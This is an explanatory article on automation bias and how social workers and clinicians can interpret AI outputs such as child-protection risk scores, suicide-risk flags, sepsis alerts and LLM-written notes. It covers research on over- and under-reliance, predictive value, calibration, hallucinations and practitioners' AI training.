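# Training and guidance for interpreting AI outputs in social work and clinical practice

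## What is automation bias, and who is prone to it?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Social workers and clinicians increasingly work with output from artificial intelligence (AI). A child protection worker may find a risk score beside a new referral, a paediatrician may get a suggested diagnosis, and a hospital social worker may open a note that software has drafted from a recorded conversation. Training and guidance on interpreting AI outputs are meant to help them decide how far to rely on such output, and much of the research behind this training and guidance concerns automation bias.

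A child whom researchers named River provides a small example. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave paediatric clinicians and trainees the records of real children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For some of the records they also had a program that underlines sentences matching the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a conclusion. The suggestion for River was "no autism", which was wrong. By an oversight, the researchers had also left in River's notes a sentence stating that River had autism. Four of the six people who saw the program's suggestion still got the case wrong. (So did three of the six who read the notes without the program, so the wrong suggestion can't take all the blame.)

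### Errors of commission and omission

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. They and their colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which trusting the automation could lead to mistakes. They defined the bias as using the machine's cues as a mental shortcut instead of carefully looking for and weighing information oneself. They distinguished two kinds of error that result from it.

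A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine, sometimes despite having the right answer available. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a nurse who went to an automated dispensing cabinet for a patient's Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug. The nurse noticed that the cabinet's screen didn't match the medication record, but assumed the screen was correct and gave the patient diltiazem, a heart drug. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped. No AI was involved, but accepting a wrong diagnosis from a model is the same kind of mistake.

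An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. In an eye-tracking experiment on reading mammograms, covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71%, but it fell to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also fixated less often and for less time in those cases, so they seem to have searched less as well as judged differently. In psychological practice, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026), an omission error occurs when a psychologist fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

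### Measuring reliance

Each of these two terms describes a single mistake. Judging whether a person relies on a tool too much or too little requires a count across many cases, including those where the tool was right.

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. Its rate is the share of wrong suggestions that a person follows. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right, and its rate is the share of right suggestions that a person rejects. Under-reliance matters a good deal in child protection, where workers often discount the scores they get. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so both rates are low.

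Lowering one rate can easily do harm by raising the other. Suppose a worker decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. At first she follows most of its suggestions. Then her employer warns her that the AI makes mistakes, and she becomes more sceptical.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
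| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Cases decided correctly (of 100) | 84 | 78 |

Because the cases are yes-or-no, she gets a case right whenever she rejects a wrong suggestion. She therefore makes 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions before the warning and 64 + 14 = 78 after it. The warning halves her over-reliance, which would look like a success to anyone who measured only that. She rejects six more wrong suggestions, but also twelve more correct ones. The AI alone gets 80 cases right, so she did better than it before the warning and does worse afterwards.

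In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the share she gets right is

*a* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − over-reliance).

With *a* at 80%, each percentage point of added under-reliance cancels four points of reduced over-reliance. Her over-reliance fell by 30 points, so the warning could afford to raise her under-reliance by at most 7.5 points, and it raised it by 15. The same change in behaviour would have helped her with a worse tool: the break-even point is an AI that is right two thirds of the time. (All this counts every error as equally bad. If a missed case of abuse is much worse than an unnecessary visit, the sums come out differently.)

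The warning also didn't improve her ability to tell good advice from bad. This ability is usually measured by d′, from signal detection theory, which compares how often she follows right suggestions with how often she follows wrong ones, after converting both rates to positions on a normal curve. Her d′ is 1.39 before the warning and 1.37 after. The warning makes her less willing to follow any suggestion, right or wrong. To improve her decisions, training has to help her tell the two apart, which suspicion alone doesn't do.

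The over-reliance rate also has a weakness, as River's case shows. It counts people as having followed the machine even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. There are two ways around this, and both appear in *Automation bias*, the standard review of the field by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011; in print 2012). They screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, focusing on clinical decision support, a generation of software before today's AI that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the fuller account.

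One way to measure automation bias is to compare people who get wrong advice with people who get none. Goddard pooled the studies that allowed this comparison and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who would have been wrong in 20 of 100 cases without advice would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice. Another way is to record a decision before and after the advice and count the switches from right to wrong. In the four papers that reported such switches, they made up 6 to 11% of cases. Goddard notes that very few of the healthcare studies stated how reliable the software was. This is a serious gap because users of a tool that is seldom wrong have few chances to switch from right to wrong, however credulous they are.

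### Does professional experience protect?

The best-known experiment on experience and AI errors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that seemed to come from an AI system, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the readers time to form a good opinion of the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Only five readers were in the very experienced group. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

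In a newer experiment, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 fictional breast cases with the help of ChatGPT and gave them to 20 radiology residents as text reports. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible "AI estimated malignancy risk" and one with a figure 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of a case. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a dedicated breast radiology rotation.

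The table sets these results beside those of the autism study, in which 11 of the 21 participants had completed their medical training.

| Study | Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, BI-RADS category | Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
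| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, choice of management | Early-stage residents (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism referral | Training not completed (10) | 68.75% | 0% |
| | Training completed (11) | 56.25% | 66.67% |

In all three studies, the more experienced people did better when the AI was wrong, but how much better varied widely. Very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study still misjudged more than half of the mammograms the AI had labelled wrongly, while advanced residents in the 2026 study were almost as accurate with misleading risk estimates as with sensible ones. The residents could evidently tell the two apart, since their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was sensible and 1 when it was misleading.

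The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A resident reading a text report already has the findings in words, so a risk figure that conflicts with them stands out. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find and grade the abnormality first, and a suggested category can influence what she sees. The residents may also have started ignoring the tool because half of its estimates were wrong, whereas the first ten suggestions Dratsch's readers saw were all good. Neither study tested these explanations.

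Both studies also lacked a condition without AI, which Dratsch's team acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. We therefore don't know how many of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms the readers would have got wrong anyway. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean the reader followed the AI, since BI-RADS has several categories to choose from. The inexperienced readers' 80% error rate is therefore an upper limit on how often they over-relied on the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or design-limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right about the size, but the direction is harder to doubt, partly because a study that did include a condition without AI found an effect in the same direction.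 In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

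The early-stage residents' results on cancer are the most worrying. They chose the right management in 92% of malignant cases when the AI's estimate was sensible, but in only 48% when it was misleading. In cases where the AI was wrong but the resident had assigned the correct BI-RADS category, 19.4% of management decisions across both groups still followed the AI, so misjudging the findings doesn't explain all of the errors.

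The autism study's results need to be read with caution because the 0% is based on four decisions and the 66.67% on six, all concerning just two children, River and one other. The study reports a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the AI (p = .031), but its test treated the 42 AI-assisted decisions as independent although each participant made two of them. Referral is close to a yes-or-no decision, so the table can be converted directly into rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. These were 33% and 44% for trained clinicians, and 100% and 31% for trainees. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, some of what looks like expert resistance to bad advice is resistance to advice in general. Participants were also no less confident when the program was wrong, with an average confidence of 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.31 when it was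 right.

It is also unclear whether experience makes pathologists better at judging AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years in the field, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again, after a two-week break, with the predictions of a real AI model. About half of the predictions were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors. Each response was scored by how far the expert moved from the first estimate towards the AI's figure, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). Someone who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5, which was roughly the average. Experience was divided into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and each step up was associated with a score 0.06 lower. But the score counts movement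 towards good and bad advice alike, so a lower score could mean that experienced experts were better at telling the two apart or just that they were more reluctant to change their estimates.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted switches from right to wrong, taking an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. They found 38 in 560 AI-assisted judgements, or 7%, which is within the range Goddard found. This is not an over-reliance rate, because the 560 include judgements for which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in, say, 140 of them, the same 38 switches would mean an over-reliance rate of at least 27%. The experts also made 29 switches from wrong to right, so switching towards the AI did slightly more harm than good on the 25% question, even though their estimates were on average closer to the truth with the AI than without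 it.

Older research suggests that experience does not always protect against automation bias, partly because experience of the task and experience of the tool can have different effects. Goddard reports that people with little experience of the task are more prone to the bias, though they also gain the most from decision support overall. But in one experiment that Goddard reviewed, familiarity with a system made people monitor it less well, and PSQH warns that such desensitisation may lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts. A later study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. An agency introducing an AI tool therefore has clear reason to worry about newly qualified workers, but veterans who have seen the tool be right for years may also be at risk. None of the experiments with AI described here included social workers, so applying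 these findings to them is an extrapolation.

### Time pressure and workload

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a machine when they are rushed or have heavy workloads. The usual theory is that these pressures use up attention, and that accepting the output is the easiest way to cope.

Rosbach's pathologists judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 cases, but the errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value against 19.4. They also moved further towards the AI's figure overall when timed (0.54 against 0.48 on the same scale). With only 38 switches to compare, the equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure doesn't affect how often they happen. Earlier experiments outside medicine had conflicting results. Rosbach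 and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

The effect of workload is also unsettled. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments in many fields, concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Goddard, however, describes an experiment in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for nine simulated patients, and varied the quality of the software's alerts, the complexity of the task and the interruptions.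 Students given wrong alerts made significantly more errors than students given no alerts. A follow-up analysis of the same experiment found no evidence that high mental load caused the errors.

One reason for the disagreement may be that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task and no distractions. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that difficulty checking the output may be a cause in such cases. They also concede that a ten-second countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of clinical work, which comes from the number of cases waiting. Most social workers would recognise that pressure too.

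## What does a practitioner need to know to read an AI output?

To tell good advice from bad, a practitioner needs some knowledge of what the output means, which depends on the kind of output. A risk score ranks a person or family by the predicted chance of a stated event. An alert usually means that a score is above a set cut-off. Text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, comes with no number unless someone asks for one, and readers have to check it differently.

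### The Colorado risk score

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in the United States, the local agency must decide whether to investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to make these decisions. Since 2020, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which represents the predicted chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the tool and reports a randomised trial of it.

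The predicted chance of removal at a score of 15 is less than a third of the chance at 20, but anyone who hasn't seen those percentages will probably assume it is three quarters. Between 1 and 15, each step adds about one percentage point on average, and between 15 and 20 each step adds about seven. The steps are uneven because the developers ranked children by predicted probability and cut the ranking into twenty groups of roughly equal size. Most children have a low chance of removal, so the lower groups differ very little, while the top group has a much higher chance. The percentage appeared in a corner of the screen and the workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score.

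The model predicts that 48 of every 100 children with a score of 20 will enter foster care. So even this score, the highest possible, is a poor basis for assuming that a particular child will be removed, although that child's predicted chance is around a hundred times that of a child with a score of 1. The most prominent number on the screen was the highest score in the household, which might have belonged to a sibling of the child the caller was worried about.

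A score of 20 also may not put a child in the top twentieth of the local caseload, because the cut-offs may come from a wider area. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) used data from the whole Denver area to set the cut-offs for a sister tool in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb (*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). Families in Douglas County are typically at lower risk, so a larger share of them get low scores.

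Practitioners most need to know that the Colorado score doesn't take the current allegation into account. The text of a new report doesn't reach the state servers that calculate the score, and most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. Grimon and Mills give two examples that workers saw in training. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may get a low score, yet state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the agency shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The team knows both the history and the allegation, and has to weigh them against each other.

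A high score also doesn't mean a visit would help much. Grimon and Mills distinguish the risk the model predicts from the benefit of another investigation, which it doesn't predict. A family the agency already knows well may be at high risk but gain little from another visit.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The team wants to prevent serious harm, but much harm never gets into an agency's records. The developers therefore trained the model to predict removal to foster care, which is recorded. Removal is a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one people care about.

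The choice of proxy matters a good deal. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which has used an earlier version of this kind of tool since 2016, at first predicted both removal and re-referral (a further report about the same child). It later dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*). Removal is a firmer sign of danger, but it is still an official decision, usually made after an investigation. If two groups of children suffer equal harm but the agency investigates one group more often, it will probably remove more children from that group, and a model trained on its records will give them higher scores. This is called label bias, because the recorded outcome (the "label") differs systematically from the real one.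 There is some reason to worry about it in Colorado. When the teams there had no score for a family, they investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills adjusted for underlying risk factors.

An outside measure of harm can expose this bias, but later removals can't, because they may be biased in the same way as the scores. Grimon and Mills used hospital records that the developers never had, and found that children with higher scores later had more admissions of kinds linked to maltreatment. The pattern was similar across the main racial and ethnic groups, though under 4% of the children were Black.

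In Douglas County, Black and Hispanic children went into care at the same rates as other children with the same scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues also found that children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as lower-scoring children to later die or nearly die. The figure was 5.63 for Hispanic children but only 1.40 for Black children. The numbers were small and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so this may be chance. Still, it shows how the same score could indicate a similar chance of removal for every group but different risks of harm.

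### Why the same alert can be right 7% or 67% of the time

Suppose a flag in patients' records predicts a suicide attempt within a year. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80 of every 100 patients who will make an attempt. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves unflagged 90 of every 100 who won't. To judge how likely a flagged patient is to make an attempt, a clinician needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted event happens. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine this value, because it also depends on how common attempts are among the patients.

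| Per 1,000 patients | General clinic (1% make an attempt) | Specialist service (20% make an attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will make an attempt | 10 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 8 | 160 |
| Patients who won't | 990 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Total flags | 107 | 240 |
| Correct flags | 8 of 107 (about 7 in 100) | 160 of 240 (about 67 in 100) |
| Attempts among unflagged patients | 2 of 893 | 40 of 760 |

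In the general clinic, the few people at risk yield 8 correct flags, while the 990 others yield 99 false ones, simply because there are so many of them. As a formula, with *p* for the share of patients who will make an attempt,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Practitioners who are comfortable with odds can use a shortcut. When a person is flagged, they can multiply the odds of an attempt by the likelihood ratio, which is the share flagged among those who will make an attempt (80%) divided by the share flagged among those who won't (10%). Here the ratio is 8, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99 in the clinic, and odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, in the specialist service.

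A nurse who has learned in the specialist service that two flags in three are right will therefore rely too much on the same tool in the clinic, where 93 in 100 flags are wrong. Someone who moves the other way, after months of false alarms, may dismiss flags that are mostly right. The absence of a flag also means different things in the two settings. About 1 in 450 unflagged patients in the clinic will make an attempt, compared with 1 in 19 in the specialist service. Interviewees for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for English health service staff, warned that people under pressure may start to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk, which would be a serious mistake in the specialist service.

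Overall accuracy doesn't help with any of this. The flag is right for 899 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right for 990.

Real tools for predicting suicide and self-harm resemble the hypothetical one, though they generally miss more people. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, sensitivity was about 45%, so the tools classed more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. In the review's table for different populations, a flag for suicide from a tool with a likelihood ratio of 8 would be right 0.08% of the time in the general population and 14% of the time among people discharged after hospital treatment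 for self-harm. A flag for repeated self-harm in the discharged group would be right 60% of the time. These figures are for one year. Over a few weeks, the events are rarer and more of the flags are wrong.

A tool can look much more accurate in a published study if the researchers chose the mix of patients. In a 2023 study by Edgcomb, which Spittal and colleagues included, 47% of the 600 children sampled had harmed themselves, and 90% of the flags were right. If only 1% of children in a service harmed themselves, fewer than 10% of flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

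Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They agree that most of the research is poor, but they identify five models that predicted well in tests on new patients. They also note the argument that services with limited resources have to judge risk somehow and currently rely on clinicians' subjective judgement.

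Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a flag. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the trade-off with ovarian tumours. A surgeon who performs advanced surgery whenever the predicted chance of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that treats a cancer. By the same reasoning, a low positive predictive value limits what a flag can justify. When 7 flags in 100 are right, it could be sensible to phone every flagged patient but wrong to admit them all to hospital.

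### Ranking and calibration

A 10% threshold makes sense only if about 10% of the people predicted to have a 10% chance of the disease really have it. This agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens is called calibration. The AUC (area under the curve), the measure developers quote most often, doesn't measure calibration.

The AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care a higher score than a randomly chosen child who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The Colorado model's AUC is 0.76, so it ranks such a pair correctly about three times in four. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from their ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear to be at negligible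 risk. Similarly, the Colorado tool's top group would still score 20 if the true chance of removal had fallen from 48% to 20%, and workers who talk only about the 1–20 score would not notice the change.

Good ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which families to discuss first, but it doesn't guarantee useful alerts. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (2020) applied a suicide-risk model to 1.4 million mental health visits in northern California. The model's AUC was 0.82, which most people would call good. Yet when it flagged the riskiest 5% of visits, only 6.4% of the flags were right, and it missed 59% of the cases in which a suicide attempt followed.

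A higher AUC can go with a lower positive predictive value. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in four US health systems. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and 20% of flags were right. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85 but 26% of flags were right, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The same score also meant different things at different sites, even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. An alert would catch 60% of cases with a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

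A practitioner also needs to know what the percentage counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), another test of the same product, reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% when researchers counted hospital stays, but about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one, when they counted each prediction separately. The lower figure is probably closer to the experience of a nurse who sees every alert.

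Practitioners often can't find out whether a tool is well calibrated, because nobody has checked. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had assessed calibration for only 15 of 167 suicide and self-harm models. For 41 of the models, developers had artificially raised the share of suicide and self-harm cases in the training data, a common technique for rare events. They corrected the probabilities afterwards in only one. Without that correction, a model may rank patients well but give percentages that are far too high.

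### Missing records and changing populations

A prediction also depends on what the records contain. In the Colorado trial, 29% of the children had no family history with child protection. The model could still use details such as age, but it lacked most of the information its predictions mainly rely on. A low score for such a child partly reflects an absence of records, which is weaker evidence of safety than a long record with nothing alarming in it. The same problem could arise when a model trained on Colorado data scores a family that has just arrived from another state. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that developers had handled missing data inappropriately in 66% of the analyses they reviewed.

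Populations and policies also change. The Colorado model was trained on referrals made between 2010 and 2014, and the trial began in November 2020. If courts had become more reluctant to remove children by then, a score of 20 would no longer mean 48%. Grimon and Mills report that 2% of all the children entered care during the trial, but it lasted only 17 months, which is too short to test two-year predictions.

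Some groups may hardly appear in the data. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024) describes two existing models that researchers wanted to use with mostly American Indian patients. The earlier test of one model had reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and in the test of the other they accounted for about 1% of visits. Good average results in such samples are almost no evidence of how well the models work for these patients. The models do not necessarily work worse for them, though. In *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* (2026), which concerns people with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids, error rates and calibration were comparable for Black and White patients in two separate periods. Practitioners can only know how well a tool works for a particular group if it has been tested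 on that group.

### Why text from a language model misleads

An LLM writes a text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It produces true and false sentences in the same way, and they read equally well. A hallucination is fluent output that states something false or reports something that was never said. It is often plausible because the LLM picks likely continuations.

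Two recent examples show how this happens. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), researchers gave a model a patient's age and clinical history, which made a rib fracture more likely. The model then reported a fracture that the radiologist's report hadn't confirmed. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026), experts checked a sample of LLM-written summaries of transcripts about people's symptoms. They judged 93.3% to be fully accurate on content, but 2.7% contained an invention that affected the patient's score. Typically the summary said that the symptoms were distressing and disrupted daily life, when those phrases came from the scoring guidance and nothing in the transcript supported them. A reader who asked only whether the output sounded right for such a patient would have missed both kinds of error.

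Omissions are harder to spot than hallucinations because nothing on the page looks wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from clinical note generation, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Because notes have many sentences, even low error rates can affect many notes. If errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰). Errors probably cluster in some notes, so the true share would be lower. Physicians who tried an AI summary of patients' charts in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) also complained of missing information more often than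 of hallucinations. One hallucination they found changed a single word, describing a patient's heart valve disease as "severe" instead of "moderate".

LLM advice can also change when the question is reworded but the facts stay the same. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and five LLMs descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. They then had an LLM rewrite the descriptions to sound more emotional or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). With emotional wording, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

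A rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy and two other models lost 13 or more, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. The most stable model, MedGemma, lost only 1.3 points but had been the least accurate to begin with. The order of the facts can matter too. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which reordering the information shifted clinical LLMs' performance by 5 to 18%. A practitioner can test a tool by giving it the same facts in a flatter tone or a different order. If the advice changes, it wasn't dependable, but consistent advice may still be wrong.

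Fluent writing is a poor guide to whether an AI output is correct. When a colleague writes a clear, well-organised assessment, the writing is some evidence that she understands the case, but an LLM writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026), psychiatric notes rewritten by an LLM were more fluent and easier to read than the originals, but they also contained clinical misinterpretations, misread abbreviations and statements attributed to the wrong person.

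A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to whether its answer is correct. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and nearly 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest share of correct answers but was overconfident, with a gap of 9 points. Of the 20 specialties, social and preventive medicine had the largest average gap, at 14 points. It is probably the specialty closest to social work, although answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a home visit.

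Even a small gap between confidence and accuracy can mislead, because a well-calibrated model may be no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If a model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Similarly, confidence in the radiology study was almost unrelated to accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.124), and one model, Grok, reported 10 out of 10 confidence on 69% of its answers. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the exact error rates will have changed. A practitioner needs figures for the version she is using, measured on work like hers.

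### Questions to ask about any output

Having used a tool for years doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. When researchers interviewed call screeners in Allegheny County, the screeners had had training but didn't know which data went into the score. Some had rerun the tool with slightly different details to try to work it out. Before relying on an output, a practitioner should be able to answer these questions:

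- What exactly does it predict or describe, about whom, and over what period?
- Is that the thing that matters for this decision, or a stand-in for it?
- What information went into it, what was missing, and what does the practitioner know that the tool doesn't?
- Out of 100 people in this service with the same score or flag, how many will turn out to have the predicted event or condition? How many without a flag will have it too?
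- When and where did someone last test this version, and did the test include people like this client?
- If it is text, which part of the record or conversation supports each important statement, and what has the text left out?
- What would happen to the client if the output were wrong and the practitioner followed it, or right and she ignored it?

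## What AI training do practitioners get, and what do the rules require?

Call screeners in Allegheny County were trained on their tool, but many social workers seem to have had no AI training, though the evidence comes from surveys that are weaker than their headline figures suggest. The rules do little to change this. Most let universities or employers decide what to teach, and hardly any mention how to interpret an AI output.

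### How much training social workers have had

In March 2025, the organisation Research in Practice surveyed social workers, employers and educators for Social Work England, the profession's regulator. It received 203 responses, 155 of them from social workers. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 86% of the surveyed social workers who had graduated in the past five years had received no specific preparation on using AI in practice during their education and training.

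The regulator's summary doesn't give the number of recent graduates behind that percentage. If they made up about a third of the 155 participants, the figure would represent roughly 43 out of 50 people, with a range of 74% to 93% from sampling error alone. Rothera and Macdonald (2025) also acknowledge in *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* that the participants selected themselves. People who volunteer for a survey on AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually worried about it, so it's hard to guess which way this would bias the result.

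Part of the 86% reflects timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after three of the five summer graduating classes in that period (those of 2020, 2021 and 2022) had left university. Their courses ended before the tools social workers now use most were widely available, so current students may be better off. Universities had less excuse for leaving out risk scores, which some agencies were already using.

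The figure covers "using AI", which is also not quite the same as interpreting it. A graduate might reasonably have reported no AI preparation despite having learned how base rates affect a screening test, while another might have reported some after a lecture on ChatGPT and plagiarism. Such lectures are probably common, since Social Work England notes that educators often treat AI as a matter of academic integrity.

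Employer training could fill gaps left by a degree, but the same survey suggests that it often can't reach the people who need it. Of the 155 social workers, 40% had used AI with direction from their employer, and 24% had used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) without any. Rothera and Macdonald think the 24% may be an underestimate, because people in their focus groups described a reluctance to tell employers about such use. They also found that some employers allow generative AI without providing guidance, and that students can get different messages about AI from their university and their placement agency.

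The practice educators who supervise students on those placements may not be able to help much. *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that none of its 50 participants knew of an AI policy at their workplace or had received guidance from a university about students' use of AI on placement. A few were trying out AI tools themselves, often in secret.

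*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, conducted with the National Association of Social Workers (NASW). Of the 1,179 US social workers who responded between October 2025 and February 2026, 63.5% had used AI in their current role. When asked about challenges, 26.6% chose "lack of training or understanding of AI technology". When asked what would help, 53.4% chose training on AI tools and their effective use, and 66.8% wanted clear guidelines on ethical use.

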